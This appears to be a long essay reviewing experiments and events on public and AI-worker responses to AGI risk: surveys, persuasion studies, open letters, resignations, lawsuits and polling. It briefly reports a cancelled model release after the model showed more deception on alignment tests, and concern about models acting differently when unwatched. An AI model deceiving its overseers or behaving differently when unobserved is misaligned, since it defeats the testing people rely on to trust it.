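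The workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. German tax advisers responded more like the Japanese employees. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised their estimate of the risk to jobs in their field. They didn't change their short-term hiring plans, but they intended to do more training and adopt more of the technology. Many tax advisers run their own firms and keep the savings when software does the work, while employees who help automate their own jobs may lose them.

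An experiment unrelated to AI shows that information can change real careers. In *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, de Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026) gave Dutch secondary pupils facts about job prospects and pay in occupations that interested them. The experiment included 28,186 pupils at 243 schools. Records covering up to seven years show that pupils who received the facts chose, and graduated from, courses with better job opportunities and higher wages.

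The Dutch pupils learned facts that helped them choose between occupations. Menon and Zhang's readers learned that AI threatened software engineers, clerks, teachers and nurses alike, which gave them no reason to prefer nursing to programming. A forecast of AGI helps students even less, since it leaves few safe courses to switch to. This may partly explain why EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign of students avoiding the degrees most exposed to AI, though students may also doubt the forecasts or simply like their subject.

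Saving is harder to predict. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, which uses the same survey as the Boston Fed's report on job fears, found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI expected to save less. Yet someone who expects machines to replace human labour has a reason to save now, because income would then go mainly to those who own the machines. This was not an experiment, so the worry may not be why these workers expected to save less. People in insecure jobs are more likely to fear AI and also have less money left to save, and the Boston Fed suspects that high prices made the problem worse.

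Several experiments registered in 2026 should give better evidence, because they record decisions as well as intentions. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen, 2026) describes a Danish trial that planned to invite over 100,000 young people who had recently finished school or were about to. Half would read that AI may improve job opportunities in the fields it affects, and half that it may worsen them. Separately, some would learn what share of the tasks AI can already do by itself in two fields they were considering, such as gardening and economics. The researchers hope to compare participants' answers with records of the courses they apply for.

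Huang, Mao and Shi (2026) planned to study the intended degree subjects of about 1,500 pupils in China (*AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*). They would assign texts to 40 whole classrooms, so that pupils couldn't pass the information to classmates in the other group. But classmates tend to resemble and influence each other, so 1,500 pupils in 40 classrooms provide less evidence than 1,500 assigned individually.

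*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) sets out a trial with 1,500 people that could help explain Menon and Zhang's result. Participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or one about an unrelated economics topic. Some then answer questions that begin by asking them to think about advances in AI, while others answer the same questions without that reminder. The comparison should show how much merely mentioning AI changes people's answers. Participants can also sign up to improve their skills, which takes more commitment than telling a researcher they support retraining.

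A fourth team has kept its design secret so that participants can't find out what it is testing. The public entry for Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, gives little more than the trial's topic (beliefs about AI's progress and decisions about learning) and its planned end date of September 2026.

The longest trial will follow students at a large American state university until 2036. *Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes a plan to show half of 3,000 students how exposed different occupations are to generative AI, which the registration confusingly abbreviates to "AGI". Those students will also be able to discuss careers with a chatbot that draws on the research. The others will see the same occupations sorted by first letter and get a chatbot that gives ordinary careers advice. The researchers will then track which subjects the students choose and what jobs they get.

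They expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations, but the usual formula gives about 0.10 for two groups of 1,500. The lower figure would be right if facts known beforehand could predict half the variation in students' outcomes. That may be possible for choice of degree subject but is much less likely for a job several years later. By then, students in the control group will also have heard a great deal about AI from other people, which will make any effect of the original information harder to detect.

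## Experiments with arguments, headlines and political speeches

Menon and Zhang gave their readers a date for transformative AI, but hardly any argument. Other researchers have tested arguments, news headlines, politicians' speeches and an hour-long session in a lecture hall. Most of these changed people's answers by a few points. One team also gave people an action to take, and very few took it.

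### One paragraph about doom

Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written short summaries of ten arguments that AI could end humanity or take away its power. They wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes the poll they ran to find out. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Respondents first gave their p(doom), here the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

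In the main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, which is very small compared with the average answer of 24% and the median of 11%. The increase may be due to chance. If the 100 people who raised their answers and the 75 who lowered them had moved at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

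The eleventh argument was a sham. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked as the third most compelling argument, though only two others did less to raise p(doom).

The real arguments may still have been better. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so two average ratings would have to differ by roughly half a point to rule out chance, and all eleven averages were between 2 and 3. Some people's answers were also hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

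The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about the dangers of ordinary human behaviour. As AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes them, people with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic, AI might help more people develop dangerous technologies, and events might move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a rival species, or as a capable agent with its own goals, raised p(doom) less. The order is unreliable because there were so few people per argument, but it agrees with Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

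### Why the experts did worst

The appeal to expert opinion ranked last at raising p(doom), below even the argument about music. This surprised Grace because campaigners constantly rely on that appeal.

The most likely explanation is that the argument cited experts' low estimates. It described experts as giving "substantial credence" to extinction or similar disempowerment, with median estimates of 0.4% to 5%. A respondent who trusted experts and had just answered 24% would have good reason to lower their answer. A reader of the poll suggested this explanation, in which the argument worked but the experts were less worried than the public. The reader also suspected that people's first answers were higher than their real beliefs, because the world would look different if the typical person truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

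People may also distrust the experts. When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers found expert opinion the least compelling argument too. One commenter blamed AI experts' poor record, including forecasts that moved by decades when the question changed slightly. LessWrong readers know that record much better than most Americans do, so the record probably explains their reaction better than the public's.

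Someone could test the two explanations with the data Grace and Young published. If people were moving towards the experts' number, those who started below it should have raised their estimates and those who started above it should have lowered theirs. If they distrusted experts, neither group should have changed its estimates much. In the meantime, campaigners would do better to follow the 2023 statement on extinction, which had many expert signatures and no percentage.

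### Sliders, buttons and counterarguments

Grace and Young also varied whether people gave their p(doom) by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice on a slider. A researcher who used only sliders could easily mistake these accidental changes for persuasion.

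People who answered with buttons gave lower estimates than people who typed, before either group had read anything. Young thinks this is because two of the buttons, "less than 1%" and "1–5%", made small answers look normal. Buttons should also hide small changes, since a person who moves from 6% to 24% presses the same button twice. Yet people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which suggests that many of the changes weren't careful adjustments.

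The answer format can affect people's estimates far more than any argument. In a survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

Counterarguments also mattered. In some of the smaller rounds, Grace and Young included a few objections under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said the argument was fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the objections, p(doom) rose overall. These were separate rounds that might have differed in other ways, but a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about one time in 80. This is stronger evidence of an effect than the main round provides for the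 arguments themselves.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm whether or not they persuade people. They fear that such talk draws attention away from biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

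Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the groups' reactions.

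The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
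| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard the researchers used to allow for testing 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. The third experiment was larger and found no fall. Its result is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

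People in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The extinction headlines made existential harm seem more possible, but participants were asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes likelihood with capability. Someone can think AI capable of ending humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

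A rating scale also can't fully test the critics' concern. A person can rate both extinction and deepfakes 9 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would need to look at budgets and regulators' agendas. The experiments do rebut the claim that ordinary readers can worry about only one AI problem at a time.

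### Speeches and a petition

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues investigated why politicians say so little about AI when voters are worried about it. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 were in a control group. The others read a short speech by a fictional politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

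The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one promised to protect workers and warned of fewer jobs and lower wages while "tech tycoons" took the gains. A balanced speech combined the two.

| | No speech | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
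| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | +0.8 points, possibly chance |

The speeches therefore changed whether people wanted politicians to act, mostly in the expected direction. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed effects of this size because their groups were smaller.

The effects on support for particular policies were less clear. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for restraining big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Since the speeches had opposite messages, the cause was probably something else they had in common. They all raised the subject and came with a test that forced people to concentrate. People could choose as many policies as they liked, so those who were paying more attention may simply have chosen more.

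The researchers then offered three real petitions on Change.org, one for each position. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only 320 people, just under 3%, did. About one in fifteen of those who said they would sign actually signed.

Some of that gap comes from the design. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the petition link as soon as people agreed to sign, but the polling company didn't allow it. The link appeared on the last screen, after questions about income, religion and smartphones, when people had finished their paid work. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey for a public website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would feel exposed, but some people may still have changed their minds about signing in public.

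Political action outside an experiment is inconvenient too, though, and signing a petition is one of its easiest forms. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million signatures. That estimate is far too high, because most Americans will never be shown the petition by a researcher.

There is only weak evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the claim depends on whether people said they would sign, and about fifteen times as many said they would as did. If that ratio held in every group, a fall of 3 points in willingness would mean a fall of about 0.2 points in signatures. Only the optimistic speech reduced willingness, mainly by making people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, as one would expect.

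This result complicates the case for campaigning on jobs instead of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the same work, suggests jobs and children as themes. But Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech was almost entirely about jobs, and it made people want politicians to intervene without making them noticeably more willing to sign anything.

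A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining effect on policy views. With that sample, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points between the pessimistic and control groups, slightly more than the speech's original effect. If half the effect had survived, they would probably have missed it. Between the two surveys, the United States had also held an election and the German government had fallen.

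Watching AI do your job is also very different from hearing a politician describe its effect on the economy. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and co-authors in which workers saw videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

### An hour at Harvard

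On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made his case in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models might be good at interpreting human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

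*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers the researchers could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

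| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The paper also reports a much larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but the average is a better guide because these medians are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. A person who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

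Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because people who have read a lot about AI risk have probably seen Soares's arguments already. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just found the arguments new and alarming might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they did, which alone would make newcomers look more persuadable. The apparent reversal among experts is based on only two people.

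Almost nobody would put these changes down to chance. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of rises and falls is 3,734 times more likely under the explanation that fits it best than if people were equally likely to move either way. But this doesn't show that the arguments caused the change, because politeness towards a speaker in the same room would also produce more rises than falls. With no comparison group, the measured change could have several ingredients:

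change in answers = effect of the arguments + effect of answering twice + wish to please the speaker

Random assignment would help separate them. Suppose the organisers had chosen half the audience by lottery to hear a talk on another subject, and had asked them the same questions before and after. Subtracting that group's change from the other group's would remove the effect of answering twice. It would not fully remove the effect of wanting to please the speaker, because each group would still know what its speaker wanted, but collecting anonymous answers a month later would reduce it.

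Everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so the results might not apply to other people, even with a perfect control group. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

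Finally, the researchers were also the talk's speaker and moderator. Soares's job is to argue that AI is likely to kill everyone, and he had a strong reason to hope the talk would work. Kestin and Soares disclose their roles and list most of these weaknesses themselves, but people with no stake in the book should run the next test.

### A paragraph or an hour

The Harvard audience's views shifted about five times as much as those of people who read one of AI Impacts' paragraphs. Other evidence casts doubt on an obvious explanation, which is that an hour of discussion persuades people better than a paragraph does.

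| Study | What people got | Who they were | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | About 500 Americans online | p(doom) up 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | 500 Americans and Dutch people online | Chance of extinction from AI up 6.8 points |
| Slate Star Codex | One long essay | Over 3,000 readers of a blog | Concern up 0.5 on a ten-point scale |
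| Kestin and Soares | About an hour of talk and discussion | 89 people at a book event | Risk estimate up 6.4 points |

In 2023, a single article or video had a slightly larger effect than the hour at Harvard. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, it raised people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles. This study had no control group either, and the Observatory exists to raise awareness of such risks. People who give an estimate, watch a warning from Elon Musk and are then asked for another estimate can guess that it is expected to rise.

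The best test of whether an essay's length matters comes from a blog post, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). The experiment assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Overall, concern about AI rose by half a point, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, though roughly a third of the participants had dropped out by then. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect, even though one was, according to its writer, only about a fifth as long as the others. The short essay lost more of its effect over the month, which the blogger attributed to noise.

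These readers already liked the blog, and most knew the subject well. One of them pointed out that people might have raised their answers to be agreeable, since they could tell whether they had read the placebo. But this would have affected all four AI essays equally, so it doesn't explain why the short one did about as well as the others at first.

Discussion may matter more than length. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, randomly assigned British adults either to read a 200-word message written by an AI model or to argue with the model about the same kinds of political issue. The conversations averaged about nine minutes and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, a substantial advantage but far less than fivefold. The study covered ordinary political questions, and the results may differ for opinions about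 extinction.

It also seems to matter whether anyone argues back. At a sold-out debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Beforehand, 92% of the audience said they were willing to change their minds. Agreement with the motion fell from 67% to 64%, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and a correction in its comments. The voting system had failed, so people had to cast their final votes by email, and nobody knows how many did. The small fall may mean nothing, but the long discussion clearly didn't produce a rise like the one at Harvard. Kestin raised objections there too, but Soares was the only guest on stage to answer them. The few lines of objections in AI Impacts' early rounds had also lowered p(doom).

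Researchers could separate the effects of length, audience and setting fairly cheaply, because the Harvard event is on video. They would ask a broad sample of people whether they would choose to attend such a talk, then randomly assign them to read a paragraph, watch the 13-minute speech, watch the whole hour at home, watch it in a full hall, or watch an hour about something else.

If the whole hour changed people's views no more than the speech did, the extra length added little. If the same video changed the views of people who wanted to attend much more than those of people who didn't, the makeup of the audience explains at least part of Harvard's result. A bigger change in the hall than at home would suggest that the setting matters. Another group could watch the hour with an opponent's replies added, to test whether one-sidedness matters more than length, audience or setting.

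The groups would have to be far larger than 89. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × 30 ÷ 5)² ≈ 560

Asking people for an estimate beforehand as well would reduce that number, since much of the variation between people exists before they hear anything.

The researchers should also follow up with participants months later and give them a chance to spend time or money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with a median length of 14 minutes changed people's opinions and got them to donate to charity. Within months, much of the change in opinion had faded, and the study's researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

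## What AI workers and the public have done about AGI

About one in fifteen of the people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition actually signed it. AI professionals have been more ready to sign, and many of them have signed four widely reported statements since 2023.

| Statement | What it asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 1,000 people at first, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
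| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | AI researchers, and public figures from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry |
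| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development | 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day |

Several heads of the largest AI companies signed the second and fourth statements, but few or none signed the others. Neither of those two statements called for any action by the companies.

No leading company paused for six months in 2023, and Musk started his own AI company that year. By May, Bengio was calling the race between companies "a vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023). The effect of the extinction statement is harder to judge because it made no specific request. In November 2023, governments including the United States and China met in Britain and acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set no limits on AI. No government has adopted the prohibition the 2025 statement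 called for.

### Asking Washington for brakes

The July 2026 letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. One of their main worries was that AI systems would start designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control.

The AI workers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A CNN story nevertheless ran under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (6abc, 2026).

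People who run AI research have asked the government for help with slowing down because they see their situation as a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, but if only one does, the other takes its customers and the danger remains. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. With a way to verify a slowdown, each company could agree to slow down if the other did too.

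The argument explains why one company won't slow down for years by itself, but companies have more freedom than it implies. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the July letter, but said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 28 August, a month after the letter, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

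In another letter from 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time, so the employees were objecting to a deal that their bosses might want, whereas an Anthropic researcher who signed the July letter was agreeing with the company's chief executive.

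By September, several company heads were calling for slower development. The letter may have contributed, but the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the same people a week before the letter appeared, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

### Two resignations

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand, but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account.

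Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he later added that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence built by AI systems that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were.

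Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told the site that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He expected that competitive pressure would force it to. His resignation is much better evidence of what he fears than of anything Anthropic has done.

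David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* criticising the company's habit of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports.

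OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Five days before the essay, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model performed poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. The next day it released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection to trial and error, since a company that cancels its worst models can still discover other problems only after release.

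### Whether to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio (2026) published an open letter telling AI researchers to leave the leading companies if they truly prioritised safety. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

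Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI. It had just secured more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments, and he wrote that it needed people like his readers. His advice would help his own organisation, though he doesn't hide this.

Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in the summer of 2026, gives a more detailed account in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) of how concern about safety can speed up the race. Someone who thinks Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals has an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and any precaution that might put it behind then starts to look harmful. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can reason the same way. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without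 speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

There is also a good case for staying at an AI company. Bengio accepts that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because that would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Employees who stay can use this fear repeatedly, rather than only once by resigning. Hubinger and Marks also showed that someone could say alarming things in public while working at Anthropic.

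Some people stay at AI companies so that they can warn everyone if something goes badly wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is sympathetic to this plan but doubts it would work. Companies will probably keep the most important information for senior staff, the evidence may be unclear, and a person can raise the alarm only once. Coxon, for example, had never spoken publicly about AI risk before his warning, and a second one would probably get less attention.

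Whether to resign may depend on the job, because a company slows down a little when it loses someone who makes models more capable, but when a safety researcher leaves, it may lose someone who would have caught a problem. Joe Benton avoided this problem by leaving Anthropic's safety team for the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Joe Carlsmith instead joined Anthropic, after years of studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he joined to help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude.

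### Who benefits from the alarm

Some critics think the alarm is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They also think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society less safe, because one failure could do more damage. AI has since advanced very quickly, particularly in mathematics and programming, but their argument is about how fast institutions adopt it.

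Others, such as David Sacks, suspect that large companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. A safety test that costs $10 million is a small expense for a trillion-dollar company but could put a start-up out of business. Limits on models that anyone can download would also remove a free alternative to the big companies' products.

These critics of regulation could cite one of Anthropic's own proposals as an example of a company writing its own rules. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to people. It would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. The federal government could have halted the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin, who wants stronger regulation, objects that the bill would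 make companies too hard to stop.

Opponents of restrictions also have interests. Days before the July letter, nearly every major technology company signed a separate letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, denying that it had ever called for a ban on downloadable models but asking for a crackdown on companies that copy other firms' models on an industrial scale (Willison, 2026).

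A company's self-interest is a reason to read the laws it proposes carefully. It is poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since a company can profit from a warning that is true. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for Coxon's actions, because he gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

### Lawsuits, protests and data centres

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Those statements had few consequences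 for the leaders when they made them. If the case goes badly for the companies, executives may speak less openly about the risks, but that would not be evidence that the risks had fallen.

Far fewer people have protested against AGI than the polls might lead one to expect. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025. This took great commitment, but it doesn't show how many others share his fear.

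Many people have acted against data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48% were strongly opposed.

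Most opponents of data centres may not have been thinking about AGI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% were worried about rising electricity rates. A data centre also has a specific location and needs approval from officials whom residents can contact, while people worried about a forecast have no such obvious place to complain. Blocking a data centre may slow AI development slightly, whatever the residents' reasons, but the number of blocked projects doesn't measure how many people fear superintelligence.

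### One per cent

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The answers measure how much AI is on people's minds better than most polls do, because the interviewer doesn't bring it up first. Three American surveys from autumn 2026 show how much such prompting matters.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
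| Pew, September–October | Very concerned about the role of AI in the economy | 50% |
| Gallup, September | The advancement of computers or technology is the most important problem | 1% |

Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1% of people named computers and technology as the most important problem at any point between March and September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living. More people report concern about AI when a pollster includes it in a list of issues. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), about as many people were very concerned about AI as about the shortage of jobs (48%), though far more were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%).

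The 421 volunteers who forecast AI's 2025 test results so well expected the public to worry about AI more than it did. Most were recruited through an AI newsletter and its X account, according to Epoch AI. The median forecaster predicted that the share of Americans naming computers or technology would rise from about 0.4% in late 2024 to 2% by the end of 2025, but it rose to only about 0.6%. The same people underestimated the combined annual revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion.

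Some forecasters who expected AGI soon did not make this mistake. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on the question about public concern.

Salience hardly rose in 2026 either, at least until September. Gallup prints an asterisk for any figure below half a per cent, and computers and technology got an asterisk in four of the seven months and 1% in the other three. Counting each asterisk as a quarter of a per cent gives:

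average for March to September = (3 × 1% + 4 × 0.25%) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.6%

That is the same as in 2025, despite the Hugging Face incident in July. It may be too early to see the effect of Coxon's resignation. Gallup's September polls usually run in the first half of the month, so many people had probably answered before they heard of him. But AI was not among the leading issues at the end of October either, when voters in the midterm elections put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran first, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

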